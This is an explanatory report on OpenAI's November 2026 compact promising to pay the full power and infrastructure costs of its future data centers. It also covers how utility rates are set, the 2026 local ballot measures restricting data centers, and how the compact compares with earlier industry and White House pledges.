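# OpenAI's National Community Compact on Data Center Power Costs

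## What did OpenAI announce, and who normally pays for a data center's electricity?

The National Community Compact is a set of promises that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published on November 5, 2026, for the American communities that will host its future data centers. Its main promise is to pay the full cost of the electricity these sites use and of the infrastructure that serves them. Before major spending begins, OpenAI will also provide "financial assurances", such as a deposit, guarantee or letter of credit, so that other electricity customers do not pay if a project shrinks or fails. Further promises deal with water, noise, secrecy and jobs. The announcement, OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, came two days after elections in which voters backed nearly every local measure to restrict data centers. According to the passage reprinted in Slashdot's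 *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026), the promises apply only to future campuses that OpenAI "owns and operates". Each campus will have its own local compact that reflects local priorities. OpenAI now prefers the term "compute campus" to "data center", as Sataua reported in *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’* (2026).

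On the same day, OpenAI released a Compute Campus Policy Blueprint, a list of requests to governments. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company wants lawmakers to hold every developer to some of its own promises, including paying for electricity and limiting non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI also requests measures it could not promise by itself, including faster upgrades to transmission lines, larger tax incentives for clean electricity, and easier grid connections for campuses that can safely cut their consumption when power is scarce (EconoTimes, *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses*, 2026). OpenAI can start keeping the compact at its own sites at any time, but the blueprint has no effect until a legislature, a regulator or Congress acts on it. It would then apply to OpenAI's competitors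 as well.

### Why an AI data center draws so much power

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that do work for people elsewhere. Banks and websites have used them for decades, but AI data centers need much more electricity. Training a language model and answering users' questions with it both require multiplying huge tables of numbers, which is fastest on thousands of specialized chips running side by side. Nvidia's H100, which developers used to train many of the leading models of 2023 and 2024, draws up to 700 watts. Almost all of that electricity becomes heat, which has to be removed. The cooling, the network and the rest of the server roughly double the power needed per chip, so a building with 100,000 H100s needs around 140 million watts. Newer chips do more computing per watt, but each one draws more power, and companies keep buying more of them.

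Engineers measure demand on this scale in megawatts (one million watts) and gigawatts (1,000 megawatts). One gigawatt is about the power use of 700,000 homes, according to *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026). That is more than all the households in Washington, D.C., and Boston use together, according to OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (Newsroom America, 2026). The 700,000-home comparison implies about 1,430 watts per home, which is roughly what a single H100 chip uses with its share of the cooling and other equipment.

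The comparison uses average household demand. A house can draw several times its average on a hot afternoon with the air conditioning on, and very little at three in the morning, while a data center draws close to the same amount all day. Utilities have to build for the busiest hours of the year, when a gigawatt covers far fewer than 700,000 homes. But the data center also keeps buying power through the quiet hours, when plants and wires would otherwise be partly idle.

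Data centers vary widely in how much power they need. Amazon is building a 250-megawatt data center in Trenton, Ohio, which would use as much power as 175,000 homes (Gioino, 2026, *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*). OpenAI plans a $30 billion campus in Georgia that is more than twelve times as large, at 3.2 gigawatts (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*). OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* cites a projection of more than 100 gigawatts of US data center capacity by 2030.

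### From a utility's spending to a monthly bill

No customer, however large, simply plugs in to a grid that can already supply 3.2 gigawatts. Somebody has to build power plants, high-voltage lines and substations, and in most of the United States that somebody is a utility, the company that supplies or delivers electricity in a given territory. It is nearly always a monopoly, because two competing sets of wires down one street would be a waste. The state therefore controls its prices. A utility commission, whose members the governor appoints in some states and voters elect in others, approves the company's rates and reviews its spending. The customers who pay those rates are ratepayers. (Utilities that belong to a city or to their own members mostly set rates through a council or a board instead.)

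The usual proceeding is a rate case. The utility files its accounts and asks for an increase; the commission's staff, consumer advocates and big industrial customers dispute the figures; the commission then decides how much money the utility may collect in a year. That sum is the revenue requirement:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × rate base)

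The rate base is the money the utility has put into plants, wires and other equipment, less what customers have already paid back through depreciation. The utility generally charges customers for fuel without a markup. It makes its profit as a return on the rate base, so it earns more by building more.

Suppose a utility raises one dollar from lenders and shareholders and spends it on a substation expected to last forty years. If the commission finds the spending prudent, the dollar enters the rate base. With an allowed return of 7.5 percent, customers pay 2.5 cents of depreciation (one fortieth of the dollar) and 7.5 cents of return in the first year, or ten cents before taxes and upkeep. The return payment shrinks each year as the unpaid balance falls. By the end of the forty years, customers have paid about $2.54 for that dollar of equipment.

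During those forty years, a data center may close or fail to reach the size its developer forecast, while most of the substation remains unpaid. The commission can make shareholders absorb the loss if it judges that the utility spent imprudently. Otherwise, the unpaid balance is what regulators call a stranded cost. Under a definition in the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey v 3.0* (2026), the utility seeks to recover that cost from its remaining customers. OpenAI's offer of financial assurances is meant to address this risk.

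### How homes, businesses and large users split the cost

Once the commission has set the total, it divides it among classes of customer, typically homes, ordinary businesses and large industrial users. For this, the utility prepares a cost-of-service study, sorting costs by function (generating power, moving it over long distances, distributing it through neighborhoods) and then by what drives them. Some costs depend on how much energy customers use over the year, while others, like meters and billing, depend on the number of customers. The largest investments mostly depend on peak demand, and analysts commonly assign these by each class's share of the peak.

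If the utility builds $1 billion of plants and lines instead of a substation, customers pay $100 million in the first year at the same rates. Suppose the utility's peak demand is 5,000 megawatts, with homes accounting for 2,500, businesses for 1,500 and large users for 1,000. Split by share of the peak, homes owe $50 million, businesses $30 million and large users $20 million. If the utility serves a million homes, each pays $50 a year, or a little over $4 a month. Utilities sell energy by the kilowatt-hour, and a household that uses 1,000 of them a month would pay about 0.4 cents more for each. Large users are billed differently, usually paying a demand charge, based on the most power they draw at any one time, as well as a charge for energy.

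A data center that accounts for 500 of those 1,000 megawatts would pay $10 million of the $100 million. It would pay the same amount even if the utility had spent all the money to serve the data center, because the study measures who uses the system at the peak, not who made the spending necessary. New customers commonly pay directly for equipment that serves only them, such as a line to their site, so the difficulty lies with shared plants and lines.

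Dividing the costs is less mechanical in practice than in the example. Analysts can use the single peak hour of the year, average the twelve monthly peaks, or combine peak demand with total use, and each choice shifts costs from one customer class to another. The parties to a rate case argue at length over which method to use. A large new customer can also help the others by paying part of the cost of existing equipment. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* makes this argument for a Michigan project, which the company expects to contribute its share of the grid's fixed costs. Whether the others benefit depends on how much new equipment the customer requires and who pays for it.

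A utility's investors normally pay first, and all its customers, including the data center, then pay them back in proportions that a commission chooses. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) recommends that regulators instead have utilities charge large users for the grid expansion that those users cause. States are also considering changes, and in early 2026, 27 of them had bills pending on how utilities should evaluate, price and connect very large customers, according to Glosser's *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* (2026).

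### Regions with one utility, and regions with a market

That account applies where a single regulated utility owns both the power plants and the wires, as in much of the Southeast and the West. Georgia Power, which will serve OpenAI's planned campus in Effingham County, is one such utility. The commission can see nearly all the costs of serving a new customer and can approve a contract that charges the customer for them.

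Elsewhere, beginning in the 1990s, many states separated the plants from the wires. Competing companies own the plants and sell their output in a wholesale market run by an independent grid operator. The local utility keeps the wires, and the state commission still sets what it may charge for delivery. The market sets the price of the power itself. PJM, the largest of these operators, covers Washington, D.C., and all or part of thirteen states from New Jersey to Illinois. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves PJM's market rules.

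PJM also holds auctions to buy capacity, meaning a plant's ability to supply power at peak demand, which it pays for separately from the energy the plant produces. Within a given area, every plant that clears the auction receives the same price. When data centers add demand faster than developers add plants, the price rises for all capacity, including that of plants whose owners paid them off long ago. Utilities and other retail suppliers pass the increase on to homes and businesses. Keerthi Ramesh, writing for the American Bazaar, cites expert estimates that data centers have added billions of dollars to capacity costs in parts of the Mid-Atlantic. A state commission has no rate case in which it could shift that increase back to the data centers, and other customers still bear it when a data center pays its own power bill in full.

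Texas also has a market, but its grid operator, ERCOT, which handles about 90 percent of the state's demand, holds no capacity auction. Generators there therefore depend mostly on energy sales, at prices that can rise steeply when supply is short. Some places mix the two systems. DTE Energy, the Michigan utility that will supply one of OpenAI's projects, trades in a regional market but also owns plants and recovers their cost through rates the state commission approves.

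OpenAI is planning campuses in Georgia and in Ohio, which is part of the PJM regional electricity market. In Georgia, a contract with one utility can cover most of what a campus costs the power system. In Ohio, other customers pay part of that cost through a market price that OpenAI does not set, and their bills don't attribute any of it to OpenAI.

### Stargate

These campuses are part of Stargate, a program that was under way long before the compact. OpenAI announced it in January 2025 to build, with partners, the data centers where it trains and runs its models. Ramesh puts it at roughly $500 billion, with the software and cloud company Oracle among the major backers. The original goal was to secure 10 gigawatts of US capacity by 2029. OpenAI reported in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 29, 2026) that it had already passed that figure and had added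 more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days.

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing power at the end of 2025, up from 200 megawatts in 2023, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, quoted by the property news service Bisnow. Most of the 10 gigawatts that OpenAI described as "secured" in April was therefore still planned or under construction. The Georgia campus, which became public in July 2026, would bring the total above 13 gigawatts, unless OpenAI had already counted it in April. Thirteen gigawatts is the average demand of about nine million households, at 700,000 homes per gigawatt. The day after the compact appeared, Friar told CNBC that the expansion would go ahead regardless of what the midterms had changed in Congress, Reuters reported in *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026).

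Much of this capacity sits at sites that other companies build or run. The flagship campus in Abilene, Texas, runs on Oracle's cloud service. In Michigan, Oracle and the developer Related Digital are arranging the power supply with DTE, and in Milam County, Texas, the energy company SB Energy plans to build generation and storage for most of the site's needs. Geman notes that OpenAI has only recently moved toward building its own data centers. The compact applies to future sites that OpenAI owns and operates, so a campus that Oracle runs for OpenAI is not covered, even though it counts toward Stargate's gigawatts.

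## What did voters decide about data centers in November 2026?

On November 3, 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers and favored limiting them in 40. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, lists 27 restrictions or statements of opposition that passed and 13 proposals to allow or welcome data centers that failed. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, which rejected stricter reviews of large developments.

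Six local votes earlier in the year also went against data centers. Including them gives the other reported figure, 46 of 47 by November 13, which McCauley (2026) reported for Ballotpedia in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Other trackers report different totals. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) covers measures whose question is itself about data centers. It counted 45 on November 3, with Harwood again the only exception, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*. Bloomberg Economics counted 46 restrictive measures that had passed or were on course to pass, according to Stock and Thornton (2026) in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting*. The headline of The Maine Monitor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections* gives twice as many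 Maine towns as Ballotpedia's November list. Some disagreement is to be expected because nobody keeps an official national register of local ballot questions, but the differences don't change the overall result.

The places that voted were not a random sample of the country. By September, 38 measures had qualified for 2026 ballots, and residents had started 31 of them by petition (Byrne, 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*). The people who collect signatures are mostly opponents in towns where a developer has already appeared. Some petitions never reached a ballot. In Joplin, Missouri, organizers submitted about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, and in Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on a data center's tax incentives. The 40-to-1 result therefore shows how people voted where opponents had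 organized, and polls are a better guide to opinion elsewhere.

Developers have won one contest since. On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, allowed the city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center that Serverfarm is already building, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). In such deals, the city typically issues the bonds and leases the property to the company, which repays the bonds through rent and makes negotiated payments instead of paying ordinary property tax. Residents had forced a referendum on two ordinances, one for $50 billion and one for $5 billion. Neither ordinance determined whether Serverfarm could build. Adding both to Ballotpedia's total makes it 46 of 49. Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a ban on December 15.

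### Which measures bind anyone

Nine of the 41 were advisory questions, which let residents state an opinion but don't change the law. The other 32 have legal force, though some apply to only one piece of land or last only six months.

| Type of measure | Where | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban (5) | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed | No new data centers in the town |
| Partial ban (12) | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed | Ranges from a ban on large sites only to a ban with narrow exceptions |
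| Six-month moratorium (3) | Maine | Passed | Halts development until it expires |
| Zoning rules (2) | Adams County, Ohio | Passed | Data centers only on land zoned for them |
| Voter-approval rule (2) | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Passed | Large projects need a public vote |
| Financial guarantee (1) | Perry, Ohio | Passed | Applies to large developers that seek certain tax incentives |
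| Rezoning (4) | Wilmington, Ohio | Failed | The land stays residential |
| Approval of a site or of deal terms (2) | Boulder City, Nevada; Ashville, Ohio | Failed | The site or terms lack approval |
| Advisory question (9) | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio | All went against data centers | None |
| Stricter project reviews (1) | Harwood, North Dakota | Failed | Existing procedure continues |

None of these measures sets what a data center pays for electricity. Towns mostly cannot do that, because state commissions approve the rates of most utilities. Towns mainly control land use, so residents angry about their bills vote on zoning. The Perry measure comes closest to OpenAI's offer of financial assurances, but it requires a guarantee to the community in return for tax incentives and does not protect a utility's other customers.

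Local laws also apply only within a town's borders, so a developer that Piqua turns away can look for land in the next township. A ban on new construction generally doesn't affect existing buildings. A council may also be able to undo or avoid a vote. When residents of Mason, Michigan, petitioned against the city's data center ordinance, the council repealed it before it could go on the ballot. The mayor said the council could re-enact it at the next meeting, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

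### A ban, a rezoning and the Harwood vote

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua approved what Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, calls outright bans. (Ballotpedia has only three full bans in Ohio, presumably because it files a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.)

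Twenty-five megawatts is enough for some 18,000 H100 chips with their cooling and other equipment. A data center that serves a bank or a hospital fits well under that limit, but a campus for training leading AI models is too large for it. OpenAI's planned site in Georgia would exceed it 128 times over. Campaigners had proposed the same limit for Ohio's constitution in the spring. Their text applied it to "aggregate" demand, which would stop a developer from avoiding the limit by dividing a campus into buildings of 24 megawatts each. Mandan's proposed ban also adds up the demand of multiple data centers.

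The four votes in Wilmington, Ohio, concerned a single project rather than data centers in general. The city had rezoned four parcels from rural residential to light industrial use for a proposed $6 billion data center. Opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a referendum, equal to 35 percent of the turnout in the last election for governor, and filed 1,529. A "yes" vote would have upheld the rezoning, but voters rejected it for all four parcels. The developer cannot build there unless the city rezones the land again.

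Janesville, Wisconsin, took a less final step by requiring a public vote before the city can sell, lease or approve development of a former General Motors plant it owns, if the project costs more than $450 million. The developer Viridian Partners proposed an $8 billion, 800-megawatt campus of 11 buildings on the site, according to Ballotpedia (2026). Residents would vote on that plan separately, and if they rejected it, each later plan above the limit would need its own referendum. Port Washington, also in Wisconsin, where the developer Vantage is building a campus for OpenAI and Oracle, had already passed a comparable rule in April by 2,710 votes to 1,371, or 66 percent. Voters there must approve any large tax incremental district, an arrangement in which a city pays for a development's infrastructure out of the extra property tax the development brings in.

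Harwood's measure was milder than any of these. It would have amended the town's charter to require an independent review of a large project's technical claims, at least one public hearing and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence before the city could approve the project. Residents rejected it by 325 to 105, or 76 percent to 24 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Several headlines overstated the result by calling it a vote in favor of data centers. The amendment would have covered other industries too, and Mayor Blake Hankey opposed it as a financial burden on a small city. It also would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already building in Harwood, with Oracle as the intended user.

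That project prompted the amendment. Hankey and the mayor of neighboring Fargo had signed non-disclosure agreements with Applied Digital in July 2025, according to a Fargo newspaper that Rogelberg cites. Michael Swartz, a software developer who led the campaign for the amendment, says residents heard of the plan about three weeks before construction began that September. He worried most about noise, with an elementary school roughly a mile away. Applied Digital says it holds town halls and one-on-one meetings well beyond what the law requires. Developers got the result they wanted only in Harwood and Clarksville, and in both places construction had begun before anyone voted. Two towns prove little, but residents may well think differently about a building already under construction than about one they can still prevent.

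### What the new governors can stop

A statewide pause would matter far more to OpenAI than a ban in a small town. The winners of the governor's races in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, all Democrats, had campaigned on stopping or pausing data center construction, as had the winners in Michigan and New Mexico. The winners in New York and Oregon promised to extend existing pauses. Stock and Thornton cite an estimate by the research company Cleanview that about 40 percent of the country's pending data center capacity is in states whose newly elected governors promised to stop or pause construction. Pauses in those states could block less than that, since a moratorium may exempt projects that already have permits.

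OpenAI and its partners are building or planning Stargate campuses in all five states with new promises of a pause: Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Michigan and New Mexico. A moratorium on new construction would affect OpenAI's future campuses, which are the only ones the compact covers. Texas has the most proposed capacity of the five states. Developers had proposed 30.2 gigawatts there by mid-September, second only to Pennsylvania's 32.2, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research summarized in *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers* (Gibbs, 2026).

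The governors may not be able to deliver what they promised. A governor signs or vetoes bills and appoints the heads of many state agencies. A big campus usually needs state air permits for its backup generators or gas turbines. An agency can examine those applications more strictly or add conditions, but it has to follow the statute, and an applicant can sue if it does not. The governors of Texas and Ohio also appoint utility commissioners, but the terms are staggered, so a new governor cannot replace them all at once. In Georgia, voters elect the commission. Cities and counties still make most land-use decisions.

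New York has had a one-year moratorium on new data centers since July, under Governor Kathy Hochul. Long and Webb (2026) reported in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* fears among AI advocates that Democrats elsewhere would follow. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Communities across the country then turned to local ballot measures instead, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

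A lasting pause in Texas, Georgia or Ohio would probably need a law, and Democrats do not control the legislature in any of the three. They took the Texas House but not the Senate. Republicans kept both chambers in Ohio but lost the House supermajority that helps a party override vetoes. In Georgia they kept the Senate, and the House was still uncalled two days after the election. A bill would need Republican votes, which it might get because many Republican voters dislike data centers.

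Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had asked the outgoing governor, Greg Abbott, to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). The legislature convenes in January, days before Hinojosa takes office, so her first decision will be what to ask of it. The new governors of Georgia and Ohio also take office in January, and none of the three can order a pause until then.

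Congress has meanwhile passed a bill to speed up federal approval of energy projects, including high-voltage transmission lines. The House gave it final passage on December 1 and sent it to President Trump, a prominent supporter of data centers. Faster federal permits would help a campus waiting for power, but the project would still need local zoning approval.

### What people object to

Opposition to data centers is widespread and has grown. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 72 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, up from 65 percent in March (Thornton, 2026, *Data Center Restrictions Make the Ballot in Dozens of US Cities*). An October poll by Bowling Green State University found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. These results are less lopsided than 40 to 1, but they make it hard to dismiss the ballot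 results as the work of a few organized towns.

*Map shows states welcoming data centers, and those pushing back* (Gibbs, 2026) reports the most detailed figures, from a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults in July and August. Sixty percent would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area. Fifty-four percent thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, 50 percent for household energy costs, and 49 percent for the quality of life of people nearby. These three figures are within five points of each other, so power bills do not stand out as the main complaint. Pew also didn't ask why people would vote against a data center, so even a larger gap would not have shown their motive.

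The figures show a limit to what OpenAI's central promise can achieve. If 60 percent of adults are uncomfortable and only 50 percent think data centers are bad for energy costs, at least 10 percent are uncomfortable without holding that belief. That is at least one in six of those who are uncomfortable, and it could be many more. Paying the full cost of electricity would not address their discomfort. Some of those who do blame data centers for their bills, rightly or not, would presumably still object to the noise or the lost farmland.

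The evidence on water, noise and land is mostly local. Grove City's new rule requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, which suggests concern about land, power and water. In Harwood, residents complained about noise, water, air quality, electricity bills, traffic and the loss of the town's character. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stresses utility costs and pollution, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control. Secrecy and tax breaks are also recurring complaints. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans resented hearing there was no money for schools while data centers received billions.

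Distrust of AI itself is the hardest motive to measure, because people worried about their jobs can cast the same vote as people worried about their well water. Megan Mullin, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Thornton that local measures give people something to use when they feel "helpless about some of these broader forces shaping our futures". If she is right, some of the opposition has little to do with any particular data center, and better terms from a developer would not remove it.

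### Data centers and the Democratic wave

Democrats gained a net 262 state legislative seats, by Ballotpedia's count two days after the election, and increased their numbers in 33 states. Little of that gain should be credited to data centers, since only ten states had a measure on the ballot and the president's party usually loses ground in midterms. Democrats gained 308 seats in 2018, the midterm of Trump's first term, when hardly anyone was campaigning about data centers.

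The wave does not explain the local results either. All six votes held earlier in the year, before the wave, went against data centers. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners said they would be uncomfortable with a data center nearby, compared with 68 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Individual races may have been different. Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate seat for the Democrats, made the issue central to his campaign and called his opponent "the face of data centers". But Democrats were winning widely that year, so his victory does not show how many votes the attack gained him.

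### The fall in technology shares

Investors at first took the election well, and stocks rallied on November 4 (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). On November 5, the day OpenAI published the compact, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4 percent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent. Nvidia fell 9 percent and its rival AMD fell 17 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power from AI data centers, also fell sharply. Estimates of the value lost range from $2 trillion to $3 trillion.

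Most reports blamed the election for the fall in share prices. *Markets plunge* (Almazora, 2026) said investors expected Democratic gains to slow data center construction. *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (Nam, 2026) also cited the prospect of a Democratic Congress regulating AI more broadly. Senator Ed Markey had said that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Even if the election caused the fall, share prices don't show how much was due to fear of a building pause and how much to fear of new AI laws.

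The timing also fits that explanation poorly. Most of the results were known on November 4, when prices rose. The Nasdaq had already fallen about 7 percent from its October 6 record before trading began on November 5, and it closed that day almost 12 percent below the record.

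## How did the compact come about, and how does it differ from earlier pledges?

OpenAI first made the compact's central promise, to pay its own way on energy, in January 2026, ten months before the compact and a week after Microsoft had promised much the same. It repeated the promise at the White House in March and in three states over the summer. By November such pledges were common in the industry. Deutscher reported that Google made a similar one, for a $17 billion data center in Wyoming, on the day the compact appeared. The pledges differ mainly in which data centers they cover and in whether a company that pays its own bill in full must also pay something for raising other customers' bills.

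### The first pledges, January to March 2026

Microsoft published *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) on January 13. President Trump had already said that big technology companies must "pay their own way", according to Latitude Media. The plan makes promises about electricity, water, jobs, taxes and local training for the data centers Microsoft builds, owns and operates. Microsoft promised to ask utilities and state commissions to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving it, with the stated goal of keeping residential customers from paying that cost. It cited a proposed Wisconsin rate for "Very Large Customers" as a model. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) said it was unclear how the company would achieve its goals.

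OpenAI's plan, *Stargate Community*, followed on January 20. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* described it as closely mirroring Microsoft's. OpenAI promised a local plan for "every Stargate site" and said its operations would not raise residents' electricity prices. It listed ways to achieve this, such as funding new power plants and grid upgrades or cutting consumption when the grid is under stress, but left the choice to be made site by site. In practice, its partners were paying much of the cost. In Wisconsin, for example, Oracle and the developer Vantage were to underwrite all the investment in power infrastructure through a special rate from the utility, WEC Energy Group. OpenAI also noted that Microsoft's pledge applies to the campuses Microsoft builds for OpenAI, so both pledges covered some sites.

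Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made its pledge on February 11, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The pledge deals more directly with market prices than the others do. Anthropic acknowledged that data centers can raise bills through both connection costs and market prices. It will pay for 100 percent of the grid upgrades its data centers need, through higher monthly charges, and will try to bring enough new generation online to match its demand. Until that generation is running, it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its data centers have raised prices, and cover the increase.

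That second commitment could be expensive. A data center that makes up 1 percent of a region's demand and raises the price by 1 percent adds about as much to the other customers' combined bills as it pays for its own power. The amount is also hard to calculate, because experts would have to model what the price would have been without the data center, and they could reasonably disagree about which power plants would have opened or closed. Anthropic did not explain how the money would reach customers. It also made no firm promise for capacity it leases in existing data centers, saying only that it was exploring ways to address the effect on prices.

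On March 4, Trump brought technology companies to the White House to sign a common pledge, according to the American Public Power Association. The signatories were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, as listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Anthropic was not among them. Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), companies agree to "build, bring, or buy" the new generation their data centers need and to pay for the equipment that delivers the power. They also agree to negotiate separate rates with utilities and to pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity. For example, if a utility builds for 1,000 megawatts and the data center draws only 400, the company should still pay for the equipment built for the other 600.

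The White House pledge relies on new supply to keep market prices steady. If every data center brought as much new generation as it consumed, prices should stay roughly where they were. But power plants take years to build, and the pledge sets no deadline for bringing the new supply online. A data center that opened before its new supply was running would raise prices in the meantime, and the signatories did not promise to compensate anyone for that.

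The pledge grew on July 23, when 23 governors, more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 data center developers joined, according to MeriTalk. All the governors were Republicans, and the pledge is not binding, as Engadget's *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers* pointed out. It may also have required little new from signatories. Latitude Media found that the pledge's terms largely match the large-load tariffs (special rates and contract terms for very large customers) that 25 utilities had already adopted or proposed. A company building in one of those utilities' territories would have to accept many of the same terms anyway.

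### OpenAI's promises in Georgia, Texas and Ohio

The day before the White House pledge expanded, OpenAI announced Project Camellia, its campus in Effingham County, Georgia. It is the first data center whose design and development OpenAI leads, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Plans 3.2GW Georgia Data Center as AI Infrastructure Spending Surges* (2026). OpenAI's first commitment in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) is that residents' electricity rates "will not go up" because of the project. It also promises to pay the full cost of the infrastructure and electric service the campus requires. This second promise partly restates existing policy, since Georgia's utility commission already bars the utility from passing those costs to existing customers, according to the American Public Power Association.

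In Georgia, OpenAI also agreed to pay for an independent auditor to check that it keeps all its commitments, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026). Residents still cannot check the main financial terms. *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia Power*, from the environmental group NRDC, quotes an objection to the secrecy of the contract's cost-recovery provisions. The objectors want the key terms made public because Georgia Power's other customers could have to pay if those provisions fall short.

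OpenAI (2026) made its next pledges in an August 7 letter to Texas Governor Greg Abbott, who had set out standards for data center developers. The company promised that "OpenAI-developed projects" would not shift infrastructure costs onto homes or small businesses. It also promised to save water, to manage noise, light and traffic, and to provide accurate information about its electricity use and public incentives. Abbott is a Republican, so OpenAI was already responding to demands from both parties well before the midterms.

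Ten days later, OpenAI (2026) announced its largest project of the summer, in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy is developing it on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. OpenAI agreed to take about 8 gigawatts there, counting only the computing equipment and not cooling. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, and pay for the grid upgrades and new transmission lines. OpenAI promised a yearly report on local hiring, community investment, and water and energy use. It also said it would work with residents on an "Ohio Community Compact" that would reflect local priorities and turn its general principles into specific public measures.

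### The pledges compared

| Pledge (2026) | Sites covered | What the company pays for | Effect on market prices | If a project shrinks or fails | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, January 13 | Data centers it builds, owns and operates | Its electricity and the grid equipment it needs | General promise not to raise prices | Contracts for power in advance | Water use by region |
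| OpenAI's Stargate Community, January 20 | Every Stargate site, including those of partners | New generation and grid upgrades, varying by site | General promise not to raise prices | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Anthropic, February 11 | Sites that partners develop for it; leased space in existing ones left open | All grid upgrades needed to connect | Covers estimated increases until new generation runs | Nothing specific | Unscheduled updates |
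| White House, March 4 | Signatories' data centers | New generation and delivery equipment | Relies on new supply | Company pays even for power it does not use | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI in Georgia, July 22 | One campus | Full cost of infrastructure and service | Promise that residents' rates will not rise because of the project | Depends on a contract with undisclosed terms | Independent auditor |
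| OpenAI in Ohio, August 17 | One campus, owned by SB Energy | Project's energy and infrastructure; SB Energy pays for grid upgrades | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Yearly report on hiring, investment, water and energy |
| National Community Compact, November 5 | Future US campuses OpenAI owns and operates | Full cost of electricity and infrastructure | No payment among the reported terms | Financial assurances | Water and electricity use; yearly updates |

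The pledges also differ in whom they protect. Microsoft's goal mentions residential customers, and OpenAI's Texas letter adds small businesses. Neither would stop a utility from shifting costs to a local factory or hospital. The compact's financial assurances are meant to protect other electricity customers in general.

### What the compact adds to the January plan

The financial assurances are the most important addition. The White House pledge already committed OpenAI to pay for equipment it did not use, but a company can keep such a promise only if it has the money. If the customer goes bankrupt, the utility has to seek payment alongside the other creditors, but with a letter of credit it can collect from a bank. This matters more for OpenAI than for Microsoft, which can pay for a failed project with profits from its other businesses. OpenAI expects to fund its Ohio lease from business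 growth and from money it has yet to raise from investors.

The compact is also much more specific about openness. In January OpenAI promised community input and transparent planning with utilities, but no regular reports to residents. It now says it will publish construction plans and noise projections before building starts, report water and electricity use, and name a local contact for questions. It will also stop requiring officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before negotiating with it, with exceptions for security and trade secrets.

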